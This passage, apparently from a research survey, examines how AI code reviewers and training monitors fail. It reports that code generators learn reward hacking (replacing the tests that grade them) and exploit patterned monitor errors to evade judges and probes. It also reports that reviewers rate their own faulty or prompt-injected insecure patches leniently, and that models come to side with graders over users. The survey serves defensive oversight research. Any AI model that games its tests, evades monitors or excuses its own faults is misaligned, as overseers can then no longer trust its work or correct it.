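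Training against a monitor doesn't always stop it from working. *Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI* (2026) found that monitors that had supplied part of the reward still flagged nearly all the hacks they were tested on, but monitors built directly into the training loss stopped flagging hacks. Nanda draws the same distinction. A monitor in the loss gives the training algorithm a direct signal about how to change the weights to evade it, while a monitor in the reward only scores finished attempts. A reviewer's written verdict would normally be part of the reward, which is less dangerous than including it in the loss.

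Nanda also doubts that tools for reading a model's internals are trustworthy enough yet to serve as a final test. If he's right, training on them would sacrifice less. This defence doesn't work for code reviewers, because companies already rely on them to decide what to release.

### A reviewer held out in name only

Perhaps the most natural compromise is to train against some monitors and keep others for evaluation. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* recommends this, and OpenAI does something similar by keeping its training checks separate from the reviewer it ships. A *held-out reviewer* is one whose verdicts the developer never uses to train or select the generator. But if the held-out reviewer misses the same faults as the reviewer used in training, the generator may learn to get past both.

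In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) tested how independent a separate judge is. They used reward models, which score another model's answers, on summaries and chat. They trained five base models on the same body of text, changing only the random seed, which determined the starting weights and which text was sampled. They then trained each base model further with five more seeds, producing 25 reward models for each task and model size. The models in each group of 25 were about equally accurate on ordinary examples.

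The researchers had one reward model choose the best of several answers and had other reward models score its choice. Reward models that shared the chooser's base model scored the choice much higher than those built on a different one. The same gap appeared in larger models, with up to three billion parameters. When the researchers trained a model to write summaries that one reward model scored highly, the reward models disagreed more, particularly those with different base models.

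This comes close to the experiment missing from the evidence on shared weights, because the starting weights varied while the body of training text stayed the same. It suggests that sharing a base model matters in itself, though the different samples of text could also have contributed. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore warn that an earlier experiment by Bai and colleagues (2022) may have understated reward hacking. That experiment used one reward model to train an assistant and a second, trained on separate human preferences, to measure the result, but both came from base models with the same pretraining data. Using different base models didn't fully prevent reward hacking either, because training exploited errors common to all the reward models in a panel.

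A rough calculation shows what a held-out reviewer from another family might add. Suppose each of two reviewers misses 20% of faults in general, and training against the first has left only faults that it misses. If their errors have correlation *r*, the held-out reviewer will miss a share 0.2 + 0.8*r* of the remaining faults. Gorbett and colleagues found average correlations of 0.36 within families and 0.26 across them, which would mean a related reviewer misses 49% and an unrelated one 41%. If the errors were independent, the figure would be 20%. Those correlations come from judging general statements, and training may favour an unusual selection of faults, so the real figures for code could be quite different. Still, the held-out reviewer would probably catch less than its usual 80% of faults, whether or not it was related to the first.

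The pattern of a monitor's errors can matter more than its accuracy. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026), models trained with penalties from a language-model judge still learned to hack, while less accurate simulated monitors with uncorrelated errors gave better results. This makes *R* hard to estimate. The scheming post suggests training against some monitors and evaluating with others whose errors are unrelated, but a commenter doubts that developers can currently find enough such monitors.

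Comparing the reviewers with each other won't reveal an error they all share. Afrin and Shihab prove this by writing each judge's score as the true quality of the answer plus that judge's error. If every judge overrates an answer by the same amount, the scores are identical to those of an answer that really is that much better. So when two reviewers both pass the invoice code, the code may be sound or both may have overlooked the same missing check, and their verdicts don't show which. Afrin and Shihab conclude that the developer needs outside evidence of quality, or further assumptions about the judges. If that evidence is imperfect, they recommend combining sources that work in different ways, such as an exact check and a held-out judge, rather than two closely related language models.

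## Whether a reviewer goes easier on its own model's code

A related reviewer may miss a fault in code, but it may also recognise the fault and rate it too mildly because of where the code came from. Researchers have measured at least three kinds of such leniency, which are often all called self-preference. A model may prefer writing in its own style to equally good writing in another. It may favour the output of a related model, such as one from the same developer or one trained on its outputs. It may also rate the same code more highly when the conversation presents it as something the model has just written.

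If a company runs the review in a new conversation, any effect of the earlier conversation should disappear. A preference for a style, or for code from the same model family, would remain because it depends on the code itself.

### Preferring one's own style

Panickssery, Bowman and Feng started much of this research in 2024 with a study of news summaries. *Style, Not Self* (Barkhordar and Thapa, 2026) recounts that GPT-4 recognised its own summaries in that study with 73.5% accuracy, without any training for the task. Further training that made models better at recognising their own text also made them prefer it more. This suggested that models favour text because they recognise it as their own. Wataoka and colleagues soon proposed a simpler mechanism, in which a judge gives higher scores to text it can easily predict, whoever wrote it, and this usually includes its own text.

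A model may prefer its own answers because they are better, which isn't bias. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) therefore compared judges' choices with reference judgments. It still found some self-preference, though less in larger models.

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, point out that even this comparison leaves something out. A judge that picks its own wrong answer over a better one has just failed at the question, so it may simply be bad at judging that question. They therefore also had each judge compare the better answer with a wrong answer from a different model. Self-preference is then

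P(judge picks its own wrong answer) − P(judge picks another model's wrong answer).

They reran four earlier studies with this control. On average, the control accounted for 89.6% of the self-preference those studies had measured, and only 51% of the earlier examples remained statistically significant.

The reanalysis included short Python problems with tests. When its own program had failed and the alternative had passed, Llama 3.3 70B still favoured its own 38.7% of the time, only 9 points more often than it favoured other models' failing programs. Seven of the 11 judges still had a statistically significant bias of 1 to 10 points on code. The remaining bias was largest in the largest models of each family, the opposite of what *Beyond the Surface* found.

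For a company that relies on a reviewer, the remaining 30 or so points in Llama's case matter more than the 9. They are ordinary misjudgments that the reviewer would make about anyone's code. Switching to a reviewer from another family would remove the 9 points, but it would reduce the rest only if the new reviewer were also a better judge.

Barkhordar and Thapa tested whether models prefer their own code when they aren't told who wrote it. They took pairs of short Python programs by two different models and had both of those models, and a third, choose the better one. Only one of four pairings showed a clear bias. In that pairing, Claude Haiku 4.5 chose its own program over DeepSeek's 75.2% of the time, while DeepSeek chose Claude's program 64.2% of the time and Gemini, the third judge, chose it 63.4% of the time. The 11.8-point gap between Claude and Gemini disappeared when the researchers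 removed comments and type annotations and gave the local variables neutral names, which didn't change how the programs ran. Claude Haiku also tended to choose the better-documented program when it had written neither, so its bias seems to be more for documentation than for its own code.

The models were also poor at recognising their own code. When five models were shown one program at a time and asked whether they had written it, their accuracy was between 49% and 58%, after correcting for models that nearly always answer yes or nearly always answer no. Guessing would give 50%. A simple trained classifier could still identify the author of most of the stripped programs, so the programs did contain clues to their authorship. They were much shorter than a typical pull request. Only one of the five models was its developer's flagship, so stronger models might do better.

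Results from other tasks are mixed. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) found that models ranked their own medical answers higher than other judges did. The effect was uneven, and the study had no physicians' ratings to check the rankings against. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) found no self-preference in the one model it tested this way, which scored its own summaries within 1.5 points of the other judges' consensus. By contrast, GPT-4o-mini scored an unrelated Qwen model's summaries 13 to 15 points above the consensus.

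Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, reanalysed an experiment in which five models chose between a person's and a model's description of the same product, film or research paper. After accounting for the quality of the text and each judge's general habits, the models favoured their own descriptions by only 1.9 points, and the true figure could well be zero. But all five chose GPT-4's product descriptions over a person's 77% to 95% of the time, while human judges did so 36% of the time. If code reviewers have a similar taste for model-written work, a reviewer from another company will have it too. The models tested are from 2024 or earlier, and Żatuchin sells measurements of how AI systems describe brands.

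In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) had 20 models choose between answers of nearly equal quality. They found that more capable models were often no less biased, and sometimes more biased. Żatuchin counted eight models that favoured their own answers and nine that favoured other models' answers.

### Favouring a relative

Li and colleagues measured *preference leakage*, a judge's bias toward models trained on data from the judge itself or a related model. In the main experiment, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 each answered the same 30,000 prompts. The researchers trained a separate copy of a smaller model on each set of answers, and the three large models then judged the trained copies against one another.

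Suppose a student wins a share *w* of its comparisons when its own teacher judges them, and a share *w*′ when the rival student's teacher does. The leakage for that student is

(*w* − *w*′) / (*w* + *w*′),

and the score for a pair is the average over both students. Each student's answers stay the same while the judge changes, so a good student can't make its teacher look biased. Li and colleagues then varied how closely the judge was related to the model that wrote the training answers.

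| Relation between the judge and the model that wrote the training answers | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| The writer had itself learned from the judge's answers | 19.3% to 22.3% |
| Same family and series (such as GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o) | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series (such as GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o) | 2.8% |

A score of 23.6% could mean that a student wins about 62% of the time with its teacher as judge and 38% with the other judge. A score of 2.8% could mean a split of only about 51% to 49%. The bias may therefore be small between a developer's successive models but large when the reviewer shares the generator's direct ancestry.

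However, every score in the table comes from one pair of students, whose teachers were GPT-4o and Gemini. When the teachers were GPT-4o and Llama, the score for the same model was close to zero. The score also dropped from 23.6% to 5.2% when the teachers supplied preferences between answers instead of the answers themselves.

Style again seems to cause much of the bias. The judges could not identify their own students' answers, but a trained classifier identified the student 82% of the time. Rewriting the answers to remove their style cut the GPT–Gemini score from 17.5% to 9.0%. The bias was larger for programming questions than for mathematics, which Li and colleagues attribute to programming having more than one acceptable answer. Running the code would leave a reviewer less room for this bias, at least for faults that show up in a run.

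*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) measured family preference in four families of open models, using 194 general prompts and never letting a model judge its own answers. To separate bias from answer quality, the researchers compared how different judges treated the same family's answers. Judges favoured their own family by 3.4 to 8.4 points, with Qwen and Yi both at 7.6. An initial comparison had mixed bias with quality. Because Qwen's answers were the best and Yi's the worst, Qwen had seemed to favour its own family by 16 points and Yi not at all.

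The bias remained after the researchers controlled for length and for people's views of quality. It shrank by 61% when they accounted for how predictable each answer was to the judge, which fits Wataoka's explanation. Answer order was a much bigger problem than model family, since swapping the two answers reversed the verdict in 55.4% of comparisons.

### Code that appears as the model's own action

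*Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) varied whether the judge itself appeared to have just produced the answer, which none of the experiments above did. The researchers tested ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. They compared a new conversation in which the user's message contained a patch (a proposed code change) with one in which the patch appeared in an earlier message from the model. They also had models write a patch and rate it in a single response.

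In the main test on code, the models wrote patches for real GitHub issues that a weaker model had failed to fix, then rated how likely each patch was to be correct. A patch counted as correct if it passed the project's own tests. The researchers used *AUROC* to measure how well the ratings separated correct patches from incorrect ones. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen correct patch gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen incorrect one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

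The AUROC was 0.99 in a fresh conversation. It fell to 0.92 when the patch was in an earlier turn by the model, and to 0.89 when the model rated the patch in the same response that contained it. This means the model rated a faulty patch above a correct one in about 1 of 100 pairs in a fresh conversation, and in about 11 of 100 when it rated the patch in the same response.

The ratings of faulty patches rose more than those of correct ones, so no pass mark can fully restore the reviewer's performance. A uniform increase would have been easier to correct, because adding one point to every rating leaves the AUROC unchanged and a developer could simply raise the pass mark. The AUROC dropped only when a model rated its own work. It stayed at 0.99 when the model rated another model's patches in the same formats, so a test on a fixed set of other models' code would not have revealed the problem.

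The researchers also used prompt injection, hiding instructions in repositories to make models write insecure patches, and kept only the patches where this had worked. In one setting, a model was five times as likely to approve such a patch when it appeared as the model's own work. Outside coding, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of leaking confidential documents at 9 or 10 out of 10 in a fresh conversation, but at 0 when the leak appeared as its own action. Reversals in the other direction were five to ten times rarer. Letting a model reason for longer did not consistently reduce this leniency.

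Khullar and colleagues note that these failures resemble collusion, though the models they tested are very unlikely to be scheming.

The exact figures may not apply to a working code reviewer. An AUROC of 0.99 is much better than reviewers usually achieve, so the task may have been unusually easy. The issues come from public repositories, so the models may have seen the fixes in training. The experiments also used short conversations instead of the long sessions in which coding agents work.

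### Whether it matters who the reviewer thinks wrote the code

Merely telling a model who had written a patch had little effect on its rating. Khullar and colleagues presented the patch in a fresh conversation and told the model that it had written the patch, that another model had, or nothing about who wrote it. Each model's average ratings typically differed by no more than half a point on the ten-point scale across these conditions.

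Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) seem to reach the opposite conclusion in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*. Ten models each chose 20 story elements from a list of 200, then rated one another's selections on a seven-point scale. The models wrote no prose, so the judges had no style to recognise. Without labels, self-preference disappeared once the researchers accounted for the quality of the selections and the strictness of each judge, and excluded two judges that gave almost everything the same scores. But labelling a selection as the judge's own rather than another model's raised its average rating from about 4.5 to 4.9, whether or not the label was true.

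The two results are closer than they look. A rise of 0.4 on a seven-point scale is about 7% of the range, and half a point on the ten-point scale is about 5%. A label probably has a small effect, especially where quality is a matter of taste, while a patch in the model's own turn has a much larger one. Leaving the author's name off a pull request is easy and may help a little, but it doesn't replace reviewing the code in a fresh conversation.

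*Self-Correction Bench* (2025) also supports the idea that position in the conversation matters. It found that models often failed to correct errors in their own output that they did correct when the same errors came from outside, with an average blind spot rate of 64.5%. Adding a word such as "However" after the error could prompt a correction, so the models had the necessary knowledge but did not apply it.

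Guey and Bougault (2026), in *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision*, found no self-preference when models decided whether to accept corrections to their own text. Four mid-tier models wrote texts that broke a checkable instruction, such as one to avoid commas. After a program confirmed that a proposed edit fixed the problem, either the model that wrote the text, in its original conversation, or a fresh model from another family decided whether to accept the edit. Across 85 comparisons, the models that wrote the texts rejected 15.3% of good edits and the fresh models rejected 20.4%. The difference was not statistically significant, and the study could have missed an effect of up to about 13 percentage points.

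This doesn't contradict Khullar and colleagues, because accepting a correction is easier than finding the fault. A generator in a revision loop might not notice that its own invoice code lacks an ownership check, but readily accept the fix when a reviewer proposes it. The comparison is also imprecise. The fresh models' rejection rates ranged from 9% to 44% depending on which author's texts they judged, so differences in their strictness could have hidden a bias in the authors.

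*Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) offers more direct evidence against a large effect. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 pieces of code, documentation and presentation scripts, and Song planted five errors in each. Reviews in a fresh session scored 28.6% on F1, a measure that combines precision and recall, compared with 27.1% for reviews in the original session. The difference was not significant, and the original session had slightly higher recall.

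One possible reason is that the errors were planted rather than made by Claude. Khullar and colleagues found the bias mainly when a model had written the code it was rating. The records are also imperfect. Song excluded one of the original-session runs because most of its findings appeared word for word in the script that wrote the results file. With that run included, the fresh session's advantage would have been significant.

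### What is left in a separate session

A reviewer that reads the code in a new session, as the Claude Code team's second agent does, avoids most of the self-attribution effect, even if it is the same model as the generator. Asking the generator to check its work at the end of the same conversation takes less compute, because the system can reuse earlier computation, but Khullar and colleagues warn that this likely makes monitoring worse.

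A reviewer in a separate session is no longer independent if it fixes the code it criticised and then judges the result in the same conversation, because it is then reviewing its own work. Repeated review in one session can also make the reviews worse. In Song's experiment, a second review in the original session, with the first still visible, scored 21.7%, significantly worse than the fresh session's 28.6%. The second review added false alarms without finding more of the errors. A difference in the language of the reviews may explain some of the gap, but a system that runs dozens of rounds of review has good reason to start each one in a new session.

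Preferences for a style or a related model persist in a new session, but they probably affect code review less than the percentages suggest. Most of the studies asked a judge to choose between two models' answers, while a reviewer usually reads one change and passes or rejects it. When a reviewer picks the best of 16 programs from one generator, a general preference for that model's work can't favour any of them, because all 16 come from the same model. For changes reviewed one at a time, adding the full 9 points measured for Llama on code to the false-accept rate in the invented table of 100 changes would raise the rate from 20% to 29%. The reviewer would then pass about six of the 20 faulty changes instead of four. This is a rough upper guess, because choosing between two programs differs from passing or rejecting one.

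*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) compared reviewers from different developers on the same planted errors. A fresh Claude session and GPT-5.4 did not differ significantly in F1 on files that Claude had written. A smaller Gemini model did no better than Claude. If the fresh Claude session had been very lenient towards Claude-written files, GPT-5.4 should have scored clearly higher, though planted errors may again hide some of the bias.

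Of the errors that Claude or the other developers' models found, only 41% were found by both. One Claude review and one review by another developer's model together found 56.7% of the planted errors, compared with 42.7% for two Claude reviews. However, the mixed pair was not significantly better than two GPT-5.4 reviews, so the gain may have come from GPT-5.4's skill at finding errors rather than from its having a different developer. Either way, the second model found errors that Claude had not reported, and nothing in the experiment suggests that Claude had noticed those errors and excused them.

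## What happens when a code generator is trained against a monitor

None of the reviewers in those experiments affected how a generator wrote its next piece of code. A reviewer used in training can, because training adjusts the generator's weights to favour code that the reviewer approves. Researchers studying this with code have mostly used reward-hacking monitors, which have a narrower job than code reviewers. The generator works on programming problems whose tests it can cheat, and the monitor flags programs that seem to cheat. Hidden correctness checks establish which programs solve the problem, so the researchers know how often the monitor is wrong throughout training.

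### Penalties and screening

Most of these experiments use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning that compares each program's reward with the average for a group of programs written for the same problem. Training then makes programs with above-average rewards more likely and those with below-average rewards less likely.

A developer can use a monitor's verdict in this process as a *penalty*, which lowers the reward of every flagged program, or for *screening*, which leaves flagged programs out of the comparison. Suppose a program earns 0.5 for being valid code and another 3 for passing the tests. In a group of four, one program is correct, one cheats the tests and two are wrong. The monitor flags the cheating program, and the penalty is 3. The table shows how far each program's reward is above or below the group's average.

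| Program | No monitor | Penalty | Screening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | +1.5 | +2.25 | +2 |
| Hacked and flagged | +1.5 | −0.75 | left out |
| Wrong (each of two) | −1.5 | −0.75 | −1 |

With this penalty, training discourages the hack exactly as much as it discourages a wrong answer. Screening stops training from encouraging the hack but doesn't discourage it. If the monitor misses the hack, both methods leave it at +1.5, the same as a correct solution.

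Whether hacking pays on average depends on the monitor's error rates and on how hard the problems are. Let *s* be the share of honest attempts that pass the tests, *r* the monitor's recall on hacks and *f* the share of honest attempts that it wrongly flags. If every hack passes the tests, the average rewards with a penalty of 3 are

hacked attempt: 0.5 + 3(1 − *r*)

honest attempt: 0.5 + 3(*s* − *f*).

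If a monitor is right 90% of the time about both hacks and honest attempts, a hacked attempt receives an average reward of 0.8. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* compares this with about 1.25 for an honest attempt, assuming the generator can solve 35% of problems, as it could when hacking usually began. At the start of training, the generator solved only about 20% of problems, and at that rate hacked and honest attempts receive the same average reward.

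### Why a pattern in the errors matters

Suppose two monitors each catch 90% of the hacks in a test set. The first misses a random tenth of them, so every kind of hack earns 0.8 on average, and the generator learns nothing it can reliably repeat from the hacks that are missed. The second always catches nine kinds of hack and always misses the tenth kind. The first nine kinds earn 0.5, while the tenth earns 3.5, nearly three times as much as an honest attempt. Training makes the tenth kind more common until the second monitor's recall falls from 90% to almost zero.

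The test set can't distinguish these monitors because they have the same recall on it. Raising the second monitor's recall to 99% wouldn't necessarily stop the generator from learning to evade it. The generator would take longer to find the kind of hack the monitor misses, but that kind would still earn 3.5.

Real monitors always have some pattern in their errors. A judge model that runs without randomness gives the same program the same verdict every time, so its mistakes depend entirely on what the program contains. A blind spot it shares with the generator produces mistakes of this kind. Because the generator already often writes the faults that the judge misses, training can reinforce them from the first step. This is a good theoretical reason to worry about reviewers from the generator's own family.

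### The December 2025 benchmark

Aria Wong, Joshua Engels and Neel Nanda compared monitors in two rounds of experiments and published the first as a benchmark in December 2025. They trained Qwen3-4B on medium and hard LeetCode problems. A flaw in the set-up let a submitted program replace the tests meant to grade it. Nobody told the model to exploit this flaw, and before training it tried to in only 0.09% of attempts. In every run without a monitor, it learned to do so within about 100 training steps. On held-out problems, these models hacked 79% of the time, and in another 14% of cases they solved the problem but still tried to replace the tests.

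The researchers then added five monitors, with three training runs for each combination of monitor and method. A perfect monitor used the hidden tests to identify every hack. Two others were copies of it with some verdicts randomly flipped, which made them 90% and 70% accurate. Another was a probe, a small classifier that reads the generator's internal activity. The last was a judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, which read the program.

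With the perfect monitor, a penalty reduced hacking to about zero and screening reduced it to 0.9%. Both methods also produced models that solved more problems than a model trained without the flaw, which the researchers had not expected.

Imperfect monitors worked better as penalties than as screens. Across all five monitors, four screening runs but only one penalty run ended with a model whose answers were hacks more than 20% of the time. Screening with the Claude judge failed in two of three runs. However, penalties harmed the model's ability to solve problems more than screening did, because they also apply to legitimate programs that the monitor flags by mistake. With equally accurate monitors, models trained with screening solved about 2.3 percentage points more problems.

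The probe worked well as a penalty even though it was right only about 80% of the time during training. None of its three penalty runs ended in hacking, while one of the three runs with the 90% accurate simulated monitor did. This seems to contradict the argument about patterned errors, since only the probe's errors could have had a pattern. But the difference is a single run, and the probe may also have responded to early signs of hacking that the perfect labels didn't include.

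In the runs that ended in hacking, the monitors' accuracy fell by about 16 points between the first ten steps and the last ten. In the other runs it fell only slightly or rose. There were too few runs to establish the cause. The generator may have learned to evade the monitors, but accuracy can also fall because hacks become more common, even if the monitors recognise them as well as before. For example, a monitor that catches 70% of hacks and correctly passes 95% of honest programs is 95% accurate when there are no hacks and 75% accurate when 80% of programs are hacks.

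### Why the same kinds of monitor later failed

The second round was much larger, with ten training runs for each set-up and twice as many steps in the coding runs. Baker and colleagues at OpenAI had reported in March 2025 that penalising a model for what it writes in its reasoning can fail to stop reward hacking and can make the reasoning less informative. In the experiments described here, the generator wrote no reasoning, so the monitors had to judge the program itself or the activity that produced it.

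In November 2026, *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions* reported that the obvious way of using a monitor, as a penalty during training, consistently led to evasion. The judge was now Qwen3 235B, a much larger model from the generator's family, and the probe was trained on examples of deception outside the coding task. With either one as the penalty, most runs still ended in hacking. Compared with before training, the generator was slightly better at solving problems honestly when the judge supplied the penalty, and slightly worse when the probe did.

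The simulated monitors mentioned earlier, whose errors were random, suppressed hacking at least as well as the Qwen judge, even at only 70% accuracy. Before training, the judge caught 67% of hacks and wrongly flagged 3.5% of honest programs. Under the reward formulas, at a solve rate of 35%, a hack would earn about 1.48 and an honest attempt 1.45, so hacking had almost no advantage. With the 70% accurate simulated monitor, which flagged 30% of honest programs, a hack would earn 1.40 and an honest attempt only 0.65. This gave the generator a much stronger incentive to hack, so the judge should have suppressed hacking considerably better. It did no better, which suggests that the generator was exploiting a pattern in the judge's errors.

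The judge's loss of accuracy during training supports this. Before training, it was 85.7% accurate on the validation programs. If it had still caught 67% of hacks at the end of a run, its accuracy would have fallen only to 67%, or by about 19 points, even if every program was a hack. In the three runs where the researchers compared it with other judges, its accuracy fell by 43%. A changing mix of programs can't account for all of that drop, unless the hacks in those runs were unusually hard to recognise for some other reason.

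The two rounds conflict less than they appear to. The probe that worked in 2025 had learned from examples of hacking on similar programming problems, including this flaw. When the researchers again trained a probe on hacks from their own coding task, it suppressed hacking. The Claude judge had a list of typical ways to cheat, including this one, and it flagged 85% to 95% of the hacks but raised many false alarms. The Qwen judge's instructions described hacking only in general terms, and the researchers set its threshold to keep false alarms rare. Under the formula, raising recall from 67% to 90% reduces the average reward for a hack from 1.48 to 0.80. The successful monitors of 2025 therefore had either information about the specific hack or high recall, and a developer who doesn't know in advance what the generator will learn may have a monitor with neither.

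The generator first got past the probe through errors the probe had made from the beginning, and later also through changes in its own internal activity. The probe scored the same programs twice, once using the trained generator's internal activity and once using the original model's. The two scores agreed at first, and the trained generator's activity began to produce lower scores only after hacking had become common. A code reviewer that reads only the finished program isn't exposed to these changes in internal activity, but it is still fully exposed to evasion through its own existing errors.

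### When removing every hack is not enough

Screening can fail even when the monitor makes no mistakes. In four of ten runs in the later experiments, the generator learned to hack although the researchers had removed every successful hack from training. They counted a program as a hack only if it replaced the tests and failed the real ones, which excluded programs that tried to cheat and failed, or that tried to cheat but were also correct. Training continued to reinforce some of these attempts, and both they and successful hacks became more common. The 0.9% in the 2025 benchmark was probably a milder case of the same problem.

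Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *HACKTRACE*, reached the same conclusion by studying monitors. They collected 173,561 attempts by Qwen3-8B at competitive programming problems and trained monitors on two sets of labels. One set marked every attempted shortcut, and the other marked only shortcuts that passed the visible tests and failed the hidden ones. On problems where the model could edit the tests, monitors of the model's internal activity were poor at recognising attempts when trained only on successful shortcuts, with an AUROC between 0.13 and 0.65 (guessing gives 0.5). Those trained on all attempted shortcuts scored between 0.96 and 0.998.

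If a developer labels a change as faulty only when it causes a failure, a code reviewer trained on those labels may learn to approve a change that lacks an ownership check whenever no test exposes the problem.

### How hard to penalise

Jiang and colleagues also used their monitor as a penalty. The monitor uses the generator's internal activity while it writes a program, so it needs no second model. A program's reward was 1 for passing the visible tests, minus a weight λ times the monitor's score, which ranged from 0 to 1. Without the penalty, 82–91% of passing solutions cheated. With λ at 2 or 10, 1–5% did, and the share of attempts that passed honestly rose from 5–8% to 27–32%.

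Weaker penalties did not prevent cheating. With λ at 1, about 30% of passing solutions cheated, and with λ at 0.5 the share was 81%, nearly the same as with no penalty in that set-up. At 0.5, the reward favours cheating even when the monitor detects it with complete confidence, because a detected shortcut still earns 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, while an honest program that fails the tests earns nothing.

For comparison, the researchers used a penalty from a classifier based only on which words occur in the program and how often. Its AUROC for detecting shortcuts in the generator's passing solutions fell from 0.96 at the start to 0.14 after 240 steps, when it usually rated honest programs as more suspicious than shortcuts. Cheating returned to 46% of passing solutions in training. The internal-activity monitor, which was not part of that run's reward, still flagged 96% of those shortcuts.

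A monitor may not need to read internal activity to survive training. Another classifier, which measured the structure of the finished code and its use of known test values, also held up for 240 steps. A monitor probably lasts longer when it relies on features that the generator can't easily change without giving up the shortcut. That would be another reason for a code reviewer to run the program.

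These results come from favourable conditions. The prompts told the model that shortcuts were acceptable, and it took them in only 0.9% of attempts under a neutral prompt. The monitors had also learned from thousands of examples of the same model's shortcuts. One monitor that did very well here reached an AUROC of only 0.634 in a different coding environment. Jiang and colleagues warn that evasion may appear sooner with stronger models or much longer training.

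A stronger penalty can also do damage. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions*, runs where the monitor contributed more to the reward ended in hacking less often (correlation −0.65), but the generator's internal activity also shifted more in ways that lowered the probe's score. With the heaviest probe penalty, scaled to how suspicious each program looked, 40% of runs collapsed and the generator largely stopped solving problems, because the monitor's verdict made up so much of the reward that correctness barely counted.

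### Designs that held up better

A more capable judge stayed effective for longer. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions* tested four judges with the same instructions. Before training, GLM 5.1 and Qwen3 235B were almost equally accurate, at 85.2% and 85.7%. After training, the generator penalised by GLM solved 19.4% of the test problems honestly, compared with 12.7% for the one penalised by Qwen. The judges' accuracy on a fixed set of programs did not predict this difference. Letting the judges reason before answering improved Qwen's accuracy at the end of training but reduced GLM's.

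Using probes as screens rather than penalties prevented the shift in the generator's internal activity, but didn't stop the generator from exploiting errors the probes already had. For judges, screening had no advantage over a penalty.

Easier problems reduced hacking with or without a monitor. In unmonitored training, all ten runs ended in hacking when the generator could solve 20% of the problems at the start. When it could solve 49%, six of ten did, and hacking appeared about 70 steps later. A successful hack earns 3.5 in both cases, but the average honest reward rises from 1.1 at a 20% solve rate to 1.97 at 49%, so the hack's lead over a group of honest attempts shrinks from 2.4 to 1.53. This fits Nanda's argument that training on a monitor is safer when the generator can earn the reward by doing the task properly.

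The researchers combined these lessons in two tasks that involved no code. In a medical chat task, they lowered the threshold, used easier questions, and used either a stronger judge or screening by a probe. Either combination reduced sycophantic answers to the level of a model trained without the flawed reward. In a biography-writing task, the improved judge stopped the model from inventing facts to make its text more detailed, but the improved probe reduced this behavior by only nine percentage points. No method eliminated reward hacking without reducing performance.

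The number of flags can fall even when the generator has no hacking to hide. In one coding run, a probe with a very low threshold flagged about 60% of programs at the start and almost none by the end. The generator's internal activity had shifted in the direction that normally accompanies evasion, but the generator never learned to hack, and the flags that disappeared had been false alarms. Without the hidden tests, a developer could easily have mistaken this successful run for a failed one.

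### What these experiments say about kinship

A monitor can lose accuracy even when it comes from a different model family than the generator. In the 2025 benchmark, a Claude model judged programs written by a Qwen model, and the judge's accuracy at identifying hacks dropped from 67% on held-out examples to about 50% during training. Some of that drop may be due to a different mix of programs, but two of the three screening runs with this judge still ended in hacking.

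A generator trained to evade one judge can also evade judges from other model families. After the generator had trained against the Qwen judge, the researchers gave its programs to three judges from other companies that had not been used in training. Accuracy had fallen by 43% for the Qwen judge, 34% for DeepSeek V4 Flash, 33% for Kimi K2.5 and 30% for GLM 5.1. The unrelated judges lost somewhat less accuracy, but the generator had trained against the Qwen judge, and that alone could explain the gap. With only three runs, the uncertainty about each of the other judges' losses is also larger than the gap. The size of those losses matters more than the gap to a company that plans to train against one reviewer and keep another in reserve.

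GLM was both an unrelated judge and the more capable model, so the comparison can't separate these two explanations for the better outcome with GLM. Zhou's comparison of judges on wrong programs has the same limitation, since those judges differed in size as well as family. It also involved no training against any of the judges.

No known study trains a code generator while varying only whether the reviewer is related to it. Such an experiment would start with a related and an unrelated reviewer that have the same recall and false alarm rate on the generator's code. It would then train a copy of the generator against each reviewer and compare how quickly the reviewers lost recall. The comparison between GLM and Qwen shows that matching the reviewers on overall accuracy wouldn't be enough. For now, the claim that a related reviewer fails faster under training rests on the argument about shared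 blind spots and on indirect evidence from other tasks.

### Learning to side with the grader

A generator can learn all of the evasion described so far by trial and error, without any notion that a monitor exists. Training might also teach a model the more general strategy of working out what its grader rewards and providing it. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) calls this *reward-seeking* and defines it by how much a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. It is hard to observe directly because a reward-seeking model and one that follows its developer's intentions behave identically whenever the grader rewards what the developer wants.

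The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, therefore changed what a model believed. They trained one copy on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos, according to which the grader prefers one way of writing a piece of code and users prefer another. They trained a second copy on documents with the preferences reversed. If *f* is one of the two ways of writing the code, the measure is

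grader gap = P(*f* | grader prefers *f*, users prefer the alternative) − P(*f* | grader prefers the alternative, users prefer *f*).

The gap is positive when the model tends to side with the grader and negative when it tends to side with users. Telling the model only about the grader would not have worked, because it might have inferred that users wanted the same thing.

They applied this to four checkpoints from a reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the model favoured the grader over users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional European law by margins that grew during training. Its preferences among those other parties changed comparatively little. The trend was clear on two of the four main sets of tasks and mixed on the other two.

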